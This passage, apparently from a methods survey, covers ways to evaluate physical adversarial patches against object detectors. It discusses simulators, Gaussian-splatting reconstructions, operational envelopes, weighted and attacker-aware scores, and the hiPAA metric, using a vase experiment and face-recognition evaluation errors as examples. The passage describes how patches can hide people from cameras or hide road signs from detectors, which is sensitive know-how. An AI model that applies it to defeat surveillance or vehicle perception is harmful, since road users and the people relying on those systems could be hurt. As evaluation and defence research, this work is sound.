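In a simulator, the evaluator can put the camera anywhere and change the weather. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine, to test attacks on the detection of vehicles, people and road signs. For each attack, its main design combines three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera elevations, eight directions, five distances and three locations, for a total of 7,200 scene conditions, compared with 20 in the vase experiment. It also includes matching images of the clean objects as a baseline and of objects covered in random noise as a control for the pattern.

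Each attack's score was the share of the clean detection result that it removed. The attacks on vehicles lowered average recall by up to 50%, while those on people lowered it by less than 20%. Some attacks on people had negative scores, which means the pattern made the people easier to detect.

When Lian and colleagues left out bad weather, night and long distances, the attacks looked much stronger. They suggest that earlier papers reported higher success rates partly because they tested a narrower range of conditions. But Lian and colleagues removed all these conditions together, so the comparison can't show which one mattered most. *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) also used CARLA, with three attacks and three detectors, and found similar results in different kinds of weather.

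To validate a simulator, the evaluator needs to compare a detector's results on simulated and printed patches, because the detector may respond to details that people overlook. This applies even to convincing images like those of Lian and colleagues, who challenge readers to pick out the simulated images in a set, then reveal that all of them are simulated. Their simulator is also a poor guide to the risk at one particular junction, because the streets and cars are models from its library.

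Another weakness is that researchers usually compute a patch outside the simulator and insert it afterwards, when the simulated light may change its appearance enough to make it fail. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, address this with UNDREAM, which connects the game engine Unreal Engine to Mitsuba. Mitsuba is a renderer that can calculate how changing an object's pattern would change the picture. Unreal Engine renders the scene, the detector processes the images, and Mitsuba uses the result to improve the pattern. UNDREAM then puts the new pattern into the scene and repeats the process.

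In the example scenes supplied with the software, this lowered a detector's mean average precision from 100% to 6.9%. The software from Phute and colleagues can vary weather, light, camera path and object shape, so it could help an evaluator look for the worst case in simulation. They report no tests with printed patterns, and we don't know how much of the effect would remain outside the simulator.

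### Reconstructing a real scene

*AdvScene*, from May 2026, tries to combine a real place with a simulator's freedom to move the camera. The method has four stages:

1. The evaluator photographs the clean scene from many positions, and software reconstructs it with 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique represents the scene as a large number of soft-edged, coloured ellipsoids, each with its own position, shape and opacity. A computer can then draw the scene from positions where nobody took a photograph.
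2. The evaluator chooses one view, called the anchor view, and uses an existing attack to compute a patch for it. The patch stays fixed from then on.
3. The software embeds the patch in the reconstructed scene.
4. The software renders the scene from controlled camera positions, with and without the patch, and the evaluator runs the target model on the images.

The third stage is the hardest because only the anchor view shows the patch. Many arrangements of ellipsoids would look right from there but wrong from elsewhere, for example if the patch floated in front of the sign. The software changes the colour and opacity of the ellipsoids already on the object's surface but keeps them in place. It also adds a dense layer of new ones to reproduce the fine pattern. When the software could not adjust this new layer, the error in the patch area rose from 0.127 to 0.333.

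The software adjusts the ellipsoids until the anchor view matches the patched picture inside the patch and the clean scene outside it. It also renders the scene from other positions and penalizes changes anywhere the patch shouldn't appear. It keeps the patch attached to the object by fitting a plane to the object's surface, putting the new ellipsoids on that plane and letting them move only slightly.

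The result is an estimate of the patch's operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which a fixed, deployed attack succeeds. If θ is a viewing condition, Θ is the set of all conditions under study, and S(θ) is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the envelope is

E = {θ ∈ Θ | S(θ) = 1}

Each θ specifies the camera's orientation, its position relative to the object, its zoom and any shift of the image. An envelope keeps information that a success rate loses. Suppose one patch works only within 5 metres of a stop sign and another only beyond 20 metres. They could have the same success rate over a whole approach, but the detector would find the sign from far away with the first patch and only within 20 metres with the second.

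### Checking the renders against photographs

The team tested the method on seven scenes, each with one object: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They attached a printed patch to the object, took photographs from different positions, and rendered the reconstructed scene from the same positions. There were about 305 images per scene. For comparison, they pasted the patch onto clean renders as a flat overlay, reshaped to fit each view.

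The target was a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, and an attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label. These are the success rates:

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | Embedded patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
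| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The methods differ most at close range and steep angles, where the printed patch almost never worked but the overlay succeeded in 59.85% of images. According to *AdvScene*, the overlay preserves too much of the patch's front-facing appearance. The embedded patch succeeded in none of those images, closely matching the printed patch.

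The paper summarizes the comparison with a "consistency" score, defined as 1 minus the absolute difference between the rendered and physical success rates. The embedded patch scores 99.30% and the overlay 93.54%. Both scores pool all the distances and angles, so an overestimate in one group can cancel an underestimate in another. When we measure each of the eight groups separately, the error averages 6.3 points for the embedded patch and 19.0 for the overlay. The pooled scores therefore make both methods look too accurate and understate the advantage of embedding the patch.

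The embedded patch is least reliable at distances of 3 metres or more. At small angles it succeeded in 42% of renders, while the printed patch succeeded in 25% of photographs. The overlay is closer to the printed patch's success rate in both long-distance groups, but underestimates it. *AdvScene* suggests that errors in the reconstruction or in the estimated camera position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels.

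Consistency within a group can be 100% even if the two methods disagree on every image. This would happen if the printed patch worked in half of the photographs and the embedded patch worked only in the renders that match the other half. Counting how often each matched pair gives the same result would be a stricter test.

The groups may also contain different mixtures of objects. A steep angle ruined the printed patch within 1 metre, but from 1 to 3 metres the steepest group had the highest success rate in the table, which is hard to explain by geometry alone. The table doesn't separate the seven scenes. Since photographs of one scene are not independent, the 0.19% could depend largely on one or two objects.

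### Sweeping the camera

After this check, the team used the method on 59 scenes of everyday objects from the CO3D dataset and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from the Waymo Open Dataset. They varied nine properties of the view, including distance, zoom and camera direction. For each property they tried 91 values, with three slightly different versions of each, which gives 9 × 91 × 3 = 2,457 views per scene and more than 210,000 in total.

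Success was highest near the anchor view and usually fell as the camera moved closer, farther away, or to one side. Rolling the camera had less effect because it leaves the visible shape of the patch almost unchanged. Zooming in helped until success levelled off or the picture lost too much of the surroundings. Larger patches worked more often but failed in the same kinds of views. Round patches did about as well as square ones.

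Photographs give some evidence that a patch hides people less effectively from farther away. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that, in a physical test with a printed patch, a detector's average precision rose from 60% at the shortest distance to 85% at 9 metres.

In the driving scenes, hiding attacks often worked better on one side of the anchor view than the other. The signs stand beside the road and the anchor view is usually oblique, so the sign becomes easier to see as the camera moves one way and harder to see as it moves the other. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR also lost the signs under different conditions from each other. These results use attack gain, which subtracts the failures that occur without a patch.

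The method also shows which training choices widen a patch's envelope. A patch computed without Expectation over Transformation almost never worked away from the anchor view. Training with rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5% helped only slightly, but rotations of up to 20 degrees and sizes from 70% to 125% helped a lot. Larger changes added little more. Training with blur and noise alone barely helped, so the improvement came mainly from the geometric changes.

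When the team moved patches from the scenes they were computed in to other scenes with the same kind of object, such as from one book to another, the success rate dropped almost to the rate with no patch. An envelope from this study therefore describes a patch in a particular scene. A patch computed from many scenes, like the one by Thys and colleagues, might transfer better.

The team changed one property at a time and kept the others at their anchor values, so the sweeps can't show how distance and angle interact. Testing every combination of three values for each of the nine properties would take 3^9, or 19,683, views per scene. An evaluator who cares mainly about two properties could test combinations of just those two. Combining 50 distances with 49 angles would take 2,450 views, about the same number as in the published sweeps.

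The driving results also go well beyond the check against photographs, which covered one classifier and targeted attacks. The driving tests used detectors and hiding attacks. *AdvScene* says its main conclusions rely on near and medium distances, where the renders agreed best with the photographs, but a traffic sign seen from a moving car is usually much more than 3 metres away. The differences between detectors are worth testing on a road, but the exact size of each envelope is uncertain.

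### Adding light and choosing what to photograph

The team did not vary light or weather in the reconstructed scenes, though both can matter as much as the camera's position. Every patch in the vase experiment did worse under the LED bulb than under the halogen, so an envelope measured under one bulb could be badly wrong under the other.

Newer versions of Gaussian splatting may let the evaluator change the light. Lou and colleagues describe versions that also estimate the direction, roughness and underlying colour of each surface, so a computer can calculate how it would look under another lamp. But tests by Schack and colleagues suggest that light is the harder thing to imitate, so relighting would need its own comparison with printed patches. A simpler option for indoor tests is to reconstruct the scene separately under each real lamp. The evaluator would also have to photograph the print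 under each lamp to get its colours right.

Rendering is most useful for deciding which photographs to take. An evaluator can first vary the camera position in the renders to find where the attack seems to start or stop working, then photograph the printed patch on both sides of that boundary. Some photographs should come from randomly chosen conditions, because the renders may miss a boundary. The evaluator should compare the photographs with the renders separately for each range of distance and angle, using the same model and type of attack as in the final test. Where they disagree, the evaluator should trust the photographs and use the renders only to help choose what to photograph next.

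## Specifying a robust score and reporting it

An evaluator who has filmed or rendered enough scenes still has to decide how to combine the results. Composite (CxO) can score higher or lower than ImageNet (CxO) on the same 20 vase scenes, depending on how much each scene counts and which conditions the attacker can choose. The evaluator should therefore define the score before the test and publish the definition with the result.

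### What to write down first

A usable specification covers seven things:

- The scenes the score is meant to represent, and the weight of each.
- The rule for success in a single frame, including what happens when the detector finds the object but mislabels it. YOLOv2 often labelled the vase "bottle" or "cup", and Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero saw "bottle" frequently even with no patch in view. They counted only "vase" boxes, so a vase labelled "bottle" was a missed vase. That makes sense for a system that searches for vases, but not for a robot that has to avoid knocking things over.
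- A baseline run in every scene, with the object and camera in the same position as in the patched run.
- A blank control of the same size in every scene.
- An effect for each scene that has fixed limits, so that an oddity such as the double boxes can't dominate the total.
- The unit for the margin of error, normally the scene.
- The model, its thresholds, the steps between camera and model, and the material of the patch. Bagley and colleagues, for example, left out the usual penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, because they showed their patches on a screen. A reader who prints one of those patches may get a different result.

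### The weighted score

For a patch P, the weighted score is

S(P) = Σ w(e) × d(P, e)

Here w(e) is the weight of scene condition e, and the weights add up to 1. The effect d(P, e) is how much the share of frames with a detection drops when the patch is added, so it lies between −1 and 1. If the weights are equal, S(P) is the difference score with double boxes counted once.

Weights based on expected use can give quite different results. Suppose one building has LED bulbs in 90% of its rooms and halogen bulbs in the rest. In another, half the rooms have LED bulbs and half have halogen, but the vase stands 10 inches behind the patch 60% of the time and at each of the other four distances 10% of the time.

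| Weights | Composite (CxO) | ImageNet (CxO) | White paper | ImageNet (O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 90% LED | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 60% at 10 inches | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Composite (CxO) loses a quarter of its score under the first building's weights and loses its lead under the second's. Equal weights are no more neutral than these, because they correspond to a place where the vase is as likely to be 1 inch from the patch as 10 inches. The 1-inch scenes are the ones that lower ImageNet (CxO)'s score.

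Uneven weights also make the score less certain, because it depends mostly on fewer scenes. If the scenes vary about equally, the score is roughly as precise as one from 1 / Σ w(e)² equally weighted scenes, which is 12 for the first building and 10 for the second, instead of 20. An evaluator who knows the weights in advance can film more scenes where the weight is high.

Choosing good weights requires evidence about use, such as a month of footage from the camera in question. Without it, the evaluator can use equal weights, say so, and publish the result for every scene so that others can apply their own weights. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero published their results for every scene and described their score as a relative measure that covers only the environments a researcher has studied. They compared it to the Bayesian information criterion, which is used to choose between models fitted to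 the same data. A score of 0.54 on these scenes therefore can't be ranked against a score of 0.60 on someone else's.

### What the attacker controls

An attacker can often choose the conditions, and no average score accounts for this. Someone who wants to walk past a security camera unseen can try several patches and positions at home, choose the best, and arrive at whatever hour suits it. Averaging in positions that this person would never use understates the danger.

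The best case has the opposite fault. Almost any patch will work in some view, so the best result over all conditions is a poor measure of risk. If a patch hides a stop sign only at dusk from 12 metres away, most drivers will never see the sign under those conditions. *AdvScene* assumes that the attacker can't adapt the patch once it is up, and that distance, camera position and surroundings are "not fully controlled by the adversary at test time".

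A better approach is to sort the conditions by who controls them, which depends on the attack:

| Condition | Stickers on a stop sign | Patch carried past a fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch on the target | Attacker | Attacker |
| Distance and angle | Each driver | Attacker, within limits |
| Time of day | Each driver | Attacker |
| Weather | Nobody | Nobody, but the attacker can wait |
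| Detector and threshold | Car maker | Camera's owner |

The score can then take the best case over the attacker's choices and an average over everything else:

S_split(P) = max over c of Σ w(u) × d(P, c, u)

where c is a choice that the attacker makes in advance and u is a combination of the other conditions. In the vase experiment, we can treat placement as the attacker's choice, and distance and light as beyond the attacker's control. A more capable attacker would look at the distance and the bulb first and then choose the placement, which moves the maximum inside the sum.

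| Score | Composite (CxO) | ImageNet (CxO) | White paper | ImageNet (O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over both placements | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Best single placement | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Best placement for each distance and bulb | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

ImageNet (CxO) is slightly ahead if the attacker must pick one placement and keep it. Its poor average comes largely from the right-hand placement, which an attacker would avoid after testing it. Composite (CxO) gains much more from being moved, because its two placements tend to fail in different scenes. If the attacker could also remove the patch whenever it would help the detector, ImageNet (CxO) would rise to 0.70, almost level with Composite (CxO).

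All four patches do best at the centre, so the second row uses only baselines that Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero measured directly. But the conclusion that the centre is better still depends on the borrowed baselines.

A maximum is also biased upward. If the evaluator tries 50 placements, the best result will be partly luck. Choosing the placement with one set of runs and scoring it with another removes this bias.

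For the conditions nobody controls, some evaluators may prefer a low quantile to an average. At the centre placement, the second-lowest of the ten effects is 0.00 for Composite (CxO) and 0.22 for ImageNet (CxO). A low quantile suits an attacker who gets one attempt and needs the patch to work whatever the light. It is less suitable for someone defending a road, because a patch that works only at night would have a low quantile of zero but still endanger everyone who drives past at night. The average is the safer default here, also because a low quantile of ten scenes depends on only one or two results.

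### One number or a profile

*AdvScene* goes further by measuring a fixed patch's success separately for each range of views. Its main output is the operational envelope, the conditions in which the patch works, rather than a single success rate. An average can differ from every result it summarizes. At 15 inches under the LED bulb, for example, Composite (CxO) has an average effect of 0.52, but its effects at the two placements are 1.00 and 0.04. Reporting only the average would omit the 1.00, which anyone trying to fix the detector needs to know about.

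Single scores are useful because a buyer comparing two detectors, or a researcher comparing 30 patches, can't weigh 20 results for each. A full profile of results also gives its publisher more room to emphasize the flattering ones. But readers can calculate the score from the profile and can't recover the profile from the score, so the evaluator should choose one headline number in advance and publish the whole profile with it.

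### Counting the scenes in which a patch works

Another summary is the coverage count, the number of scenes in which the patch clearly works. It needs two cut-offs. The evaluator keeps only scenes where the detector reliably finds the bare object, for example in at least 80% of frames, and then counts a scene if the patch removes at least half of those detections.

The first rule leaves 14 of the 20 vase scenes. Composite (CxO) works in 11 of them, ImageNet (CxO) in nine, white paper in seven and ImageNet (O) in five.

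The count is easy to explain, and double boxes or large negative values can't distort it. It also suits the vase data, where most results were all or nothing. It allows a simple comparison with the blank control, white paper, which works in seven scenes. Composite (CxO) works in all seven and in four others. ImageNet (CxO) adds two scenes to the seven, and ImageNet (O) adds none.

But the cut-offs can decide the winner:

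| Share of detections the patch must remove | Composite (CxO) | ImageNet (CxO) | White paper | ImageNet (O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 75% | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 95% | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 100% | 7 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

ImageNet (CxO) is perfect more often, while Composite (CxO) has more partial successes. At the 50% cut-off, Composite (CxO) leads because of two scenes, both at 5 inches on the right. Under the LED bulb, Composite (CxO) removed 253 of 500 detections, three more than the minimum. Under the halogen bulb, ImageNet (CxO) removed 198 of 404, four too few. A change of four detections in each scene would have tied the patches at ten successes each.

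The baseline cut-off matters less in this experiment. Raising it from 80% to 81% drops the two halogen scenes at 5 inches and gives counts of 9, 8, 7 and 5 out of 12. Lowering it to 50% adds the halogen scenes at 15 inches and gives 13, 11, 9 and 7 out of 16. The order stays the same in both cases, though the lead shrinks to one scene at 81%.

With so few scenes, the count is also imprecise. The Wilson interval is 52% to 92% for 11 out of 14, and 39% to 84% for nine out of 14. The coverage count is a good secondary figure in a report, but a poor headline because it leaves out too much, including all the 1-inch scenes.

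### Adding stealth, looks and cost

An attacker also cares whether people notice a patch and what it costs. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack Meets Computer Vision*, a survey that they later expanded to 86 attack methods, combine such concerns in a single score called hiPAA. It is a weighted sum of six parts, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Effectiveness is 1 − (accuracy under attack / accuracy without it), the same kind of ratio as the share of baseline detections removed.
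- Robustness is the number of factors that a method takes into account, out of six: other models, lighting, background, distance, angle and rotation.
- Stealthiness, aesthetics and practicability are ratings on a five-point scale by 30 people, whom the team briefed beforehand.
- Economics is higher for cheaper attacks. Where a paper gave no costs, the team estimated them from experience.

These are the scores of two patches meant to hide people. T-SEA is a conspicuous pattern, and LAP is a cartoon-style design on a T-shirt.

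| Part | Weight | T-SEA | LAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Robustness | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Stealthiness | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Aesthetics | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Practicability | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Economics | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| hiPAA | | 0.60 | 0.73 |

LAP comes out well ahead, although it removes only about half of the detector's accuracy and T-SEA removes nearly all of it. That order may be right for a wearer who has to pass guards as well as cameras, but it depends on the weights. If effectiveness had a weight above about 0.45 and the other five weights shrank in proportion, T-SEA would win. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights can't suit every situation and suggest adapting them to the user's priorities.

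A sum also lets strength in one part make up for total failure in another. An ordinary T-shirt, with an effectiveness of about zero, would score 0.70 and beat T-SEA if someone tested it against all six robustness factors and it got full marks for stealth, looks, practicality and price. Multiplying the parts would prevent this, as would requiring a minimum effectiveness before the other parts count.

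The robustness part is the most misleading for anyone interested in changing scenes, because a paper gets credit for considering distance or lighting, whatever the results were. A patch that works at every distance gets the same credit as one that fails at most of them.

The effectiveness figures also have problems, because Wei and colleagues took them from each paper's own tests. Thys and colleagues gave no numbers for their printed patch, so the 0.75 listed for it must describe digital images. The 2018 stop-sign attack by Eykholt and colleagues gets 0.85, which is close to its indoor frequency count. Using the outdoor count of 72.5% would lower its hiPAA from 0.76 to 0.72, level with ShapeShifter. The FCA camouflage has an effectiveness of 0.76, but the same formula gives only 0.06 for the simulated test by Lou and colleagues. Wei and colleagues advise readers to treat this part cautiously.

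T-SEA's low economics score is probably due to its designers displaying it on a screen. A typical paper patch gets 0.99, which would add 0.07 to T-SEA's total. The human ratings are also uncertain, since *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* lists subjectivity among the limitations of user studies of stealth. The six parts are a useful checklist of what an attacker might care about, but the total does not reliably rank attacks by physical strength. An evaluator should report cost and stealth beside the effect instead of adding them to it.

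### What missing pipeline details cost

Knowing the model's name is not enough to reproduce a score. The best evidence comes from a neighbouring field, where people alter their photographs before posting them so that face-recognition systems can't match them. These attacks are digital, but their scores depend on the same kinds of choices. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) compared how 13 such methods from 2021 to 2026 had been evaluated. Three had no public evaluation script.

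A recognition system normally finds the face, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and crops it. It then calculates how similar the result is to a stored face, and declares a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Only the earliest of the 13 methods was tested on photographs aligned this way. For most of the others, the model received the whole photograph or a rough crop. Ten methods used the same four thresholds, one for each recognition model, and no paper in the chain explains where the values came from.

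Two papers scored the same method on the same photographs with the same stated thresholds, but their results for one model differed by up to 23.7 points. When Parlayıcı and colleagues ran one released method, they measured 31.6% success where its paper reports 75.79%, and they could not fully explain the gap. Changing how the software scales pixel values before they reach the model also moved some individual results by up to 25 points.

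They also took protected photographs they had already scored as whole images and rescored the same files with aligned faces. A standard attack's success rate fell from 54.8% to 24.4%, while that of their own earlier attack fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. The one method that had originally used alignment did 25.2 points better with it, so the usual whole-image scoring had inflated most methods' success rates and ranked the methods wrongly.

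The copied thresholds caused a separate error. They should wrongly match about 1% of pairs of different people. They matched 0.8% to 2.0% of these pairs on aligned faces, but 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs, because photographs of different people also share backgrounds and framing. A threshold that is too low makes it harder to avoid a match and easier to impersonate someone. With corrected thresholds, the success rates of two published impersonation methods dropped by about half, from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%.

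Another finding, from Parlayıcı and colleagues, applies directly to the difference score. They varied the strength of the standard attack and measured how much success it lost with aligned faces. They also measured the underlying change in similarity, which doesn't depend on any threshold.

| Largest pixel change (of 255) | Success on whole photographs | Success lost with aligned faces | Change in similarity |
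|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | 2.7 points | 0.030 |
| 16 | 59.6% | 22.2 points | 0.037 |
| 32 | 96.3% | 5.2 points | 0.028 |

The loss in success varies eightfold, while the change in similarity hardly varies. A weak attack has little success to lose, and a very strong one can weaken a lot before it starts to fail. Counts of 0 or 500 detections in the vase scenes have the same limitation. An evaluator can reduce it by saving the highest "vase" score in every frame, even when that score is below the threshold. The published vase table lacks those scores, so it doesn't show how thoroughly a patch hid the vase.

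Research on robots shows how hard it is to compare results across a field without shared definitions. In *SoK*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots controlled by large AI models. The tests and metrics differed so much that the team often had to replace numbers with labels such as "high" and "medium". Of the seven attacks that manipulate what a robot's model sees, six have "high" effectiveness and one has "medium", so a robot maker can't tell from the labels which attack to defend against first. The team also found that few papers on defences measured how much a defence harms normal performance, and that most tests used only simulation or a few kinds of robot. They call for a common protocol that separately scores the model's text, plans, simulated behaviour and real behaviour.

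### A sample report

A report on Composite (CxO) using the published vase data could look like this. It includes the test's weaknesses because readers need them to judge the score.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack | Hiding attack on a green vase |
| Patch | 2-inch square, computed against YOLOv2, printed at 1200 dpi on office paper; one print |
| Detector | YOLOv2; objectness threshold 0.5, non-max suppression threshold 0.4 |
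| Camera | e-CAM130_CUXVR, 2.8 mm lens at f/2.8; exposure, focus and white balance locked |
| Resizing of frames before detection | Not stated |
| Success in a frame | No box labelled "vase"; a vase labelled "bottle" or "cup" counts as hidden |
| Scenes | 5 distances × 2 placements × 2 bulbs, black background, 500 frames each |
| Weights | Equal |
| Baseline | Vase found in 78% of frames; measured at the centre only and reused for the right |
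| Order of runs | No patch first, white paper second, this patch last; not randomized |
| **Score** | **0.536 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.77, from 20 scenes)** |
| White paper of the same size | 0.241 |
| Score beyond white paper | 0.295 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.50) |
| Best single placement | Centre, 0.58 |
| Score by distance (1, 5, 10, 15, 20 inches) | −0.03, 0.52, 0.63, 0.56, 1.00 |
| Score by bulb | Halogen 0.71, LED 0.37 |
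| Scenes where the patch removes at least half the detections | 11 of the 14 with a baseline of at least 80%; white paper 7 |
| Worst scene for the patch | Centre, LED, 1 inch: −0.84 |
| Not tested | Other vases, prints, detectors, backgrounds and camera angles; rebuilt scenes |
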